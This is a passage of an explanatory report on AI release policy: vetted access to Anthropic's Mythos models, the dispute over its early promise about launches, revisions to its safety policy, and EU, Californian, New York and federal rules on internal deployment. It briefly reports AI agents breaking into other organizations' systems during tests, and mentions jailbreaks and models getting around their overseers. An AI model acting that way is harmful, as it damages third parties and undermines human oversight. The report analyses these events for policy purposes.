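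Safeguards can also fail. A universal jailbreak would unlock many of the blocked abilities, giving anyone who knew it something close to Mythos without having to apply for access. Anthropic says testers had found no such jailbreak in Fable 5 by the end of June, but it expects people to find some eventually. The government's response to Amazon's narrower jailbreak shows that a lot can depend on how severe people judge a failure to be.

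A developer can also change what the public can do with a model without launching or withdrawing one. Anthropic's new filter in July made Fable 5 less useful for some programming work, and a more precise filter could later reverse that. Launch dates would not capture either change, so a record would also need to list which tasks the public could do with the model and when.

### Head starts and favored firms

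Supporters of vetted access argue that it gives defenders time to prepare. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Early repairs can also protect people who never use the model. For example, Mythos Preview found a way for an attacker to take full control of a machine running Linux, the software behind most of the world's servers. Linux's maintainers fixed the flaws, which protects everyone who installs the update.

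Glasswing partners have found thousands of flaws, which is good evidence that early access is useful, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. The number repaired before attackers could find them would be a better measure of the head start early access gives defenders than the number found.

The head start over other companies' models can also be short. On June 26, less than three months after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking test, while generating about a third as many tokens. This showed that a rival could reach a similar level on at least one test before the end of Anthropic's own six-to-twelve-month estimate, although Sol had safeguards, so criminals did not immediately gain the same ability.

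A narrow list also excludes many defenders. During the June shutdown, more than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift its ban. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they argued that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who protect computer systems. Giving defenders a head start is a reason to admit them before attackers, but it does not justify excluding defenders who would use the model safely. Better vetting could admit more of them, although access could leak from each additional organization.

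Critics also worry about favoritism. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were early participants in both Glasswing and Daybreak. A smaller competitor without access would face companies that could find flaws faster. Glasswing's ban on other uses limits this advantage to security. A customer in a general preview, such as the one for GPT-5.6, could gain an advantage in almost any kind of work, though perhaps only for a few weeks.

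Favoritism is more worrying when the government controls the list. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that officials could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The example is hypothetical, but without a published list or rules for choosing its members, outsiders would have trouble finding out if it happened.

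Some of the president's allies also objected to the restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, warned against departing from the pro-innovation strategy Trump had set out a year earlier. Sacks was concerned about the race for AI leadership, while the Center for American Progress was more concerned about unchecked power. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and allow courts to review the decision. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent and fair.

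Large developers had more influence over the government's framework than small ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to Fortune. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the August preview of the finished framework. The White House said it had consulted many more companies than those three, but the developers left out could not prepare for the rules because they had not read them.

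Restricted access also makes it difficult to check a developer's claims. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it could not safely publish the details of flaws that had not yet been fixed. For many of them, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can reveal the description, and anyone can confirm that it produces the same code. A match shows that Anthropic had written the description by the date it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or how many false alarms the model raised for each real discovery.

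## Promises not to advance the frontier with a launch

Anthropic had kept a finished model from the public before Mythos Preview. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of launching it. Two of Anthropic's founders had earlier seen OpenAI hold back GPT-2. Dario Amodei led the team that built the model, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued publicly for withholding it, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts.

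Some people who spoke with Anthropic's leaders in those years came away believing the company had promised not to advance the frontier with a launch. This is the best-known rule of restraint that applies to only one stage of release, and people still disagree about whether anyone at Anthropic promised to follow it.

### What Anthropic published in 2023

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, a long account of the company's strategy dated March 8, 2023. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, since building such models for safety's sake may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

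Anthropic generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier abilities, even without publishing anything. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

Keeping research private limited what rivals could learn, and delaying the launch limited public access. Neither changed what the model could do or how much staff could use it. Anthropic wrote in the same document that programming models were already making AI researchers more productive, but its caution about launches did nothing to limit that.

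Saying the gap was "smaller" does not mean it had closed. One reader in the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* took the passage to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of anything the public could use. Anthropic was also describing a decision it had already made about one model, and did not promise to treat the next one the same way.

Amodei's public remarks were similar. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration in AI that began in late 2022, and that it had done a lot to "stay on the frontier" only after that. On the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, he opposed racing ahead, building far bigger models than other companies, and stirring up excitement about the latest advances. He thought safety research needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". A listener could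 reasonably conclude that Anthropic meant to stay level with its competitors or slightly behind them, but Amodei did not rule out taking the lead.

### What Moskovitz and Branwen remembered

The stronger version of the rule comes from private conversations. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post suggests that this was Anthropic's general attitude around 2022, but not a firm public commitment.

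Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave a fuller account in *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT-4*, an online discussion from March 2024. He had talked with Amodei in late October 2022 and recalled that Anthropic planned to invest heavily in scaling and to build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, while giving outsiders access only to "second-best models". It would wait for another company to raise the level of public models and then catch up, so that it could stay competitive without contributing to a race. Branwen thought Anthropic's first two public models fitted this plan. Claude 2 could handle longer texts than other good models of its time, but it was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

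Both accounts are recollections of private talks, and Branwen wrote his down more than a year later. Moskovitz's original statement is no longer online, so his account is available only as quoted by other people. It is also unclear when his conversation took place. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. Several people are less likely than one to have misheard in the same way, but the accounts don't show whether Amodei was making a promise or describing his plans at the time.

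Anthropic employees gave different accounts of whether the company's strategy had been to stay behind the state of the art. One said that before he joined, he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. He had never thought it meant staying behind. Critics replied that other employees had told them it did mean that. Later, at a social gathering, some employees said that staying behind had been a priority in practice a couple of years earlier, but never an explicit commitment.

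The rule that Moskovitz and Branwen described can be written as a formula. Let *P*(*t*) be the score of the best model that other developers have released by time *t*, and let *m* be the largest lead that does not yet count as "meaningful". Anthropic may then launch a model with score *c* only if:

*c* ≤ *P*(*t*) + *m*

In Branwen's version, *m* is zero or less, because Anthropic releases only models that others have already matched. Moskovitz's version allows some lead without specifying how much. Neither version limits the score of a model that Anthropic does not release.

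Critics often quoted a leaked investor presentation against Anthropic. In it, the company predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The critics thought Amodei could not honestly have told investors this while telling Moskovitz that Anthropic would avoid a meaningful lead.

Branwen saw no direct contradiction, because a company can be far ahead without releasing its best model. He imagined a market with two leading developers. A newcomer might have to spend $10 billion to build a competitive model, and the leaders could then cut their prices or release improvements they had been holding back, so most companies would not try. Other participants doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to sell a substantially better product than its main competitor.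 They had a point about how investors would have understood the presentation, but Branwen's example shows that a company could obey the rule and still build a large internal-public gap.

### The dispute over Claude 3

The argument became public in March 2024, when Anthropic launched the Claude 3 models. The company said that the largest, Claude 3 Opus, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also argued that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

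Critics argued that the announcement was misleading if Opus did not outperform its competitors, and that if it did, Anthropic had misled the people who had joined, funded or supported the company because they believed it would not push the frontier. Defenders replied that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment and that Opus was at best slightly better than GPT-4.

Whether Opus was better than GPT-4 depended on the test and the version of GPT-4. Anthropic's announcement mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was then a year old. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on every benchmark where the participants found scores for both. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. One participant tested the models on 267 Connections puzzles from The New York Times, in which players sort words into groups.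 GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus scored 27.3.

Other evidence favored Opus. It did especially well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the person who had compiled the benchmark comparison thought it probably beat every version of GPT-4. After using Opus for a day, one defender changed his mind slightly and concluded that it advanced the frontier "at least a little". He found it noticeably better at programming and mathematics, even though it scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo in both.

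Later that month, Opus took first place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer. Versions of GPT-4 had led the ranking since May 2023, according to Slashdot's *Claude 3 surpasses GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena for the first time*. Someone enforcing the rule with standard benchmarks would have allowed the launch, while someone using Chatbot Arena and setting *m* at zero would have forbidden it. The Arena result also came too late to inform the launch decision, because the public has to use a model before voting on it.

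Even people who agreed about the scores could disagree about "meaningfully". One defender compared Opus with the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that standard, hardly any single launch would break the rule. But a competitor's customers may switch to a model that is only slightly better, and the competitor may then hurry its next release. If the purpose of the rule is to avoid a race, *m* should depend on how large a lead provokes competitors, and that lead might be quite small.

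"Launch" was also ambiguous. Claude 3 was plainly a public release, but it was unclear whether a competitor's model counted once it was announced or only once it was released. Anthropic's main comparison covered models that customers could already buy. A separate document compared Claude 3 with announced but unreleased models, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. If an announced model counts as a match, *P*(*t*) rises earlier and Anthropic can launch sooner.

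A launch also includes the marketing. Some people were willing to discount Anthropic's claims as normal exaggeration. One critic answered that outsiders can't hold a company to its commitments if they can't treat its public statements as evidence. The critic was right to count the marketing when judging a promise meant to prevent a race, because a company's claim to lead the world can put pressure on competitors even if their benchmark scores are close to its own.

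One participant asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. He reported that the company said no, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it was released. If this second-hand report is accurate, Anthropic itself rejected the argument that the gain was too small to matter. The answer doesn't show what Amodei said in 2022, because Anthropic could have had such a policy then and later abandoned it.

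Another defender thought many critics had failed to distinguish between current intentions, commitments that extreme events might override, and solemn vows. The evidence fits an intention best. Anthropic held Claude back, and its leaders spoke against racing, but nobody has produced a statement in which the company bound itself for the future. An intention can still mislead people if a company knows they are treating it as a promise. Even one of the defenders agreed that Anthropic had benefited from its reputation for restraint among effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that supplied many of its early employees. The company could have corrected the impression in a sentence, but the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* complained that it still had not clarified its position when it launched that model in June 2024.

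### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Defenders also argued that Anthropic had already explained its real position in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Six months earlier, in the same document that described its restraint with the first Claude, the company had announced plans for such a policy, a public commitment to develop models above a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards.

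The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by the danger they posed. A higher level required stronger containment, such as better protection of the weights against theft, and stronger safeguards for users. Anthropic could build and launch models of any capability, provided its safety measures met the requirements for their level. Because containment matters as soon as a model exists, the policy applied well before launch.

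Anthropic deliberately left competitors' models out of the calculation. It measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so that one company's dangerous release would not become an excuse for the next. The result is nearly the reverse of the rule that Branwen remembered:

| Model | Early rule, as Branwen remembered it | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Better than every competitor's model, with adequate safeguards | Hold back | May launch |
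| No better than a competitor's public model, without adequate safeguards | May launch | Hold back |

A company could follow both rules by launching only models that are adequately safeguarded and that others have already matched. One critic had read the 2023 policy as a promise to scale safely while remaining at or behind the frontier. The text allowed that reading because Anthropic did not mention any earlier rule in it, and the policy was the obvious place to announce a change of mind about leading the frontier, if there had been one.

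Anthropic has revised the policy several times. In 2023 it promised to define the requirements for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4, but the updated policy contained no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which redefined the levels as increasingly strict safety measures and no longer required Anthropic to define them in advance. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the main version history did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

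Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0, from February 2026, by giving up its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have applied whatever its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

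In Branwen's account of 2022, competitors' progress determined when Anthropic could launch a model it had already built, but in 2026 their progress became a reason for Anthropic to keep building. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the danger of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Kaplan's argument is strongest if competitors would continue regardless of what Anthropic did. It is weaker if some of them watch Anthropic before deciding how fast to go, because they would then be responding partly to its decision to continue.

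In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. It still cited the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

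### The November 2026 statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The IPO raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. A day earlier, the Center for AI Safety organized the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

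More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute. People who want to slow AI down signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, pointed out that the signatories disagree about almost everything else (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). They were therefore probably not all defending one ideology, though some had other reasons to object to Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded its competitor xAI.

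The center's main example of a weakened pledge was the February decision to drop the unilateral commitments to pause. The change was substantial, but Kaplan had explained it to a national magazine, so "quietly" describes it poorly. The word better describes the missing definition of ASL-4.

The statement's signatories object to the race to build AI that improves itself, and most of that work happens inside the company. The statement doesn't mention launching a model ahead of competitors, the main complaint in 2024. Anthropic could have followed the early rule perfectly, selling only second-best models, and still used its best model to build a better one. On the day of the flotation, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on AI self-improvement.

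*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's response to the wider criticism. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safe, and to show that a careful company could also succeed commercially. The spokesperson added that the company remained "true to our vision". This response defends competing at the frontier, since a company that falls far behind has less influence on its competitors' behavior. It does not explain why Anthropic dropped particular pledges, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule of waiting for others to go first.

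### A model for partners only

Whether Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, would have broken the early rule depends on whose wording one uses.

In its 2023 account, Anthropic contrasted safety research with "public deployments". Mythos Preview was not publicly deployed, so it passes a test based on that contrast. The case looks like 2022 again, except that partners as well as staff can now use the model. However, Anthropic also said in 2023 that it was careful about demonstrating frontier abilities. Under a strict reading, the Glasswing announcement, which included test results and descriptions of flaws, would depart further from that caution than giving partners access did.

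Branwen remembered the promise as a limit on access. If Mythos Preview was better than anything competitors had released, its partners were getting the best model instead of the second-best, and Anthropic broke that rule when the first partner began work, several weeks before the announcement, regardless of how few partners there were. The number might matter under Moskovitz's wording, which depends on whether supplying about 50 organizations counts as a "launch". Glasswing had a public announcement, a price list and paying customers, as most launches do, but the public could not sign up.

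The rule's purpose shows more clearly than its wording whether it covers Glasswing. If the rule is meant to avoid provoking competitors, it should cover Glasswing, because competitors heard about the model on the same day as everyone else and could respond to it. It should allow Glasswing if the aim is to keep new abilities from the general public. Branwen described his version as a way to avoid contributing to races, so by that standard the announcement would count against Anthropic even if no partner had ever used the model.

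Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills, a reason that had little to do with competitors. It launched Fable 5 once it had stronger safeguards, although it still expected to be months ahead of many other companies. The early rule would have required Anthropic to wait until at least one competitor caught up, however good its safeguards were.

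## Where laws and company policies place the line

Anthropic never had to define what would count as advancing the frontier with a launch, because nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. Lawmakers need to be more exact, because a company has to know when its legal duties begin and a regulator has to be able to show that they have begun. The laws and bills of 2024 to 2026 are therefore a good guide to which lines can be defined precisely in writing. The main ones aim to reduce risk, and none of them forbids advancing the frontier.

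### Three legal events in the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. A company's duties under the Act depend on three events with similar names:

- *Making available on the market* means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- *Placing on the market* means making it available there for the first time.
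- *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to another organization or "for own use in the Union".

If a developer sells access to a new model to one European bank in March and to another in May, it makes the model available both times but places it on the market only in March. The definitions set no minimum number of customers, so an enterprise preview in Europe should place a model on the market just as a public launch would. If the developer's engineers in Paris had been using the model in a programming tool since January, the developer may have put that tool into service two months before the first bank got access.

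The tool matters because the Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model together with the parts that let people use it, such as an interface, software tools and permissions. The Act can apply to a system once a company puts it into service, but it applies to a general-purpose model only once the company places it on the market. A regulator who wanted to apply the Act to a model that only staff use would need to argue that internal use can amount to placing the model on the market.

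The Act also has two exemptions for research, one based on the purpose of the finished AI and the other on when the work takes place. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

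### Whether the Act covers internal use

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo reviews the arguments for and against reading the Act as covering internal use. He considers the question open but thinks the Act could cover most internal use.

His simplest argument about AI systems rests on the words "own use". A developer that gives its European staff an internal programming agent supplies a system for its own use in the Union, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal systems from external ones. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, and to foreign companies if the system's output is used in the EU. A company could therefore run a research agent entirely in California and still come under the Act if it sends the agent's results to its engineers in Dublin.

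Pistillo also argues that a company places a system on the market when it uses the system in its own business. EU rules on deforestation define "in the course of a commercial activity" roughly this way, and the European Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the phrase, and it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

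He finds a different argument more persuasive for general-purpose models. It uses Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, which can help to interpret the articles but cannot override them. The argument has three steps:

1. Staff who want a model to do research need to connect it to code, tools and computer chips, which turns it into part of a system.
2. The company puts that system into service when it lets staff in the EU use it.
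3. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.

The duties for general-purpose models would then apply even if no customer had ever used the model. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on specialized, usually less capable models but not those built on the most capable ones.

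The best argument that the Act does not cover internal use is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only drafts emails for the sales team would probably qualify. It is harder to argue that a model is not essential when it writes much of the code for a commercial successor, though its developer could reply that engineers would have finished the successor without it, only later.

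### The limits of the research exemptions

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly because of the word "sole". A general-purpose model that both helps researchers and answers customers has more than one purpose. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used in research stay under the Act. It also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term.

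Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to separate scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process in a pilot plant or at full scale. This suggests looking at an AI project's scale and purpose. Training a small model to deceive in order to study deception would count as scientific research. Work on getting more out of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

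Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous pure-science project. The EU's data protection law defines scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and an AI company would presumably prefer that definition. The purpose of research can also be unclear, because a learning method discovered out of curiosity may underlie the next commercial model.

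Article 2(8), which exempts earlier testing and development, is compatible with covering internal use. Pistillo reads it as protecting the work done before anyone, including staff, uses the system. The line then falls between training a model and deploying it internally, which is earlier than most people would look for a release. That line can also be hard to find. Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave staff several unfinished snapshots, and staff use grew over time. A regulator would have to decide which snapshot was the first one in service.

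If a developer launches a model in Europe, the Act and its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, require the developer to assess the most serious risks over the model's entire life, including development before launch. A later decision to launch can therefore make what happened in training legally relevant. If the developer never launches the model, the same training and internal use may fall outside the Act, unless Pistillo's argument about internal systems succeeds.

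### The dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

These exemptions became important in 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

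Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act exempts such testing as research. The exemption for scientific research is a weak defense for a general-purpose model that the developer sells or plans to sell. Article 2(8) fits better because it expressly covers testing, but it applies only before a model reaches the market or enters service. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face breach and reached selected customers in June, the exemption therefore depends on whether the test took place before the model first became available in Europe.

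An unreleased OpenAI model also took part. If people had used it only for testing, the company has a good argument that it was still in development. If European staff were using it for their daily work, then under Pistillo's reading it would be in service and no longer exempt. The Commission cannot fully settle the dispute about testing without taking a position on internal use.

The Commission could also argue that an agent loose on the internet is being tested in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned exercise to gather data outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Exempting laboratory tests makes sense because companies should look for dangers before they launch a model, but that reason is weaker when a test harms people outside the laboratory who never agreed to take part.

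### California

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, draws a clearer line between staff and outsiders. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying ...". A company that only uses its own model internally therefore does not deploy it, however many employees it has. The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, and a company can be the "deployer" of a system that only its own staff use.

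The definition of deployment excludes access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". METR's ten days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 would therefore not count as deployment, but a bank's use of a preview to write trading software would. This is close to the earlier distinction between testers and customers.

Access is harder to classify when it serves more than one purpose. Many Glasswing partners had used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Deployment had already begun if they were mainly repairing their own software, but not if they were mainly evaluating the model. SB 53 gives no rule for deciding which purpose is "primary", and a company has some control over the answer because it writes the terms of access.

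A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model. The report gives the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

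These large developers also have duties that do not depend on deployment. They must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers;
- describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally";
- describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
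- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Both large and small developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as critical incidents only if they lead to death or injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer probably wouldn't have to report it, unless the damage was enormous or the agent had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

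### New York

New York started with a broader definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one available to others. It excluded training or developing "the frontier model" and evaluating that model or other frontier models. Read literally, it did not exclude using a finished model to build a different one, so that use could have counted as deployment.

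The original bill would have banned deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer could have broken the law by letting its own staff use a model that posed such a risk. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing power for the new model cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes as bringing the act closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

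The amended *Section 1420* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines "deploy" the same way California does, including the exclusion for evaluation. A company's own use no longer counts as deployment. The amendment also removed the special rule for distilled models, so a distilled model now has to meet the general threshold for computing power.

New York kept some control over the earlier stages. The New York State Assembly's version of the amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same main duties on internal use as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. This line is unusually early because it can apply before training begins. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its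 contacts, but it need not describe any model, so the state could know that a developer was active without knowing what it had built.

### Proposed federal laws

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to an advanced AI system "outside the custody of the developer". Unlike the state laws, it has no exclusion for evaluation. Giving an outside tester a copy of the weights would clearly provide access outside the developer's custody. It is less clear whether the definition covers a tester who sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

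The bill places another line much earlier, when a company takes steps to begin training an advanced system for use in commerce. The company then becomes a covered developer and must take part in a testing program run by the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or weights on request. It may not deploy a system unless it has met these obligations. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day.

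A newer proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from July, follows California in counting a model as deployed only when a third party gets access to it, and in excluding access for evaluation. A developer's safety framework would have to explain how it decides whether to "internally utilize" a model, even if that use would not be extensive. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face might qualify, though California's definition would probably exclude it.

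### Gaps in the rules for internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, examines the EU AI Act, the two state laws and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and identifies three gaps: unclear scope, checks at fixed times on systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information.

Neither California nor New York defines the word "extensively" in its law, so its scope is unclear. A company could plausibly describe fifty engineers using a model all day as either extensive or limited use, and the same is true of one automated agent running thousands of experiments overnight. The duty to submit risk summaries reduces this problem because it applies to any internal use, but a summary is due only if the company has made an assessment.

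Checks at fixed times suit products that change in distinct versions, but an internal model may have no such versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company could honestly call each change minor. In principle, the EU's Code of Practice handles this better. It requires developers to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, including through new tools or more computing power, though developers still judge which changes are material.

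Regulators' lack of information about internal models is the hardest gap to close. A regulator may not know that an internal model exists, whereas customers, journalists and competitors all reveal something about a public one. California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test results. In the EU, developers must submit detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market, so before then a regulator may have only a general account of the company's safety procedures. Regulators will at least be able to use New York's disclosure statements to identify which companies to ask.

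Kwon and Casper argue that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no effective enforcement for models that stay inside the company. They are partly wrong about the penalties, because the fine also applies to a developer that refuses to take part in the testing program, even if it deploys nothing. But they are right about detection, because officials can demand a model's weights only if they know which company to ask, and a company that never releases the model gives them few clues.

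Other industries show that earlier supervision is possible. Inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants, and drug companies submit plans and results to regulators before and during trials. A similar regime for AI would need a threshold that exempts small experiments, because a duty to report every test would burden harmless research and make the important reports harder to notice.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta promise

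Developers' safety policies can cover stages that the law leaves unclear. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability in areas such as hacking, and also during development for models that reach "Critical". Pistillo notes that the framework also tracks the ability to accelerate AI research, including a system's ability to improve itself. The framework applies to frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and to AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend the capability frontier.

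Google's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first if it could substantially accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second if it could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google extended its safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach these thresholds. Google may therefore review a model that speeds up research even if it doesn't plan to release it, though Google decides what counts as large-scale.

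According to Pistillo, version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) defines internal deployment as covering models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". This has the same weakness as Stix and colleagues' definition, since a model would no longer count as internally deployed if even one outside tester had access.

For internal use, OpenAI therefore looks at gains in capability, Google at the scale of use and the effect on research, and Meta at who has access. OpenAI's rule for internal agents comes closest to treating an advance of the frontier as an event in itself, but the advance only brings the agent under the framework. OpenAI can still go ahead if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

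Companies can revise these policies, as Anthropic has done. But SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York will require the same from January. A company's promise about internal use can therefore become legally binding while it remains in the published framework, even if no lawmaker would have drawn the line there.

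### Which duties begin at which stage

Lawmakers have avoided a test of whether a model advances the frontier. Both state laws instead define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A model trained with more than that remains a "frontier model" even after competitors overtake it, and a more efficient model trained with less could be the best in the world without meeting the definition. The White House's June 2026 order has a similar mismatch because its threshold is based on hacking ability.

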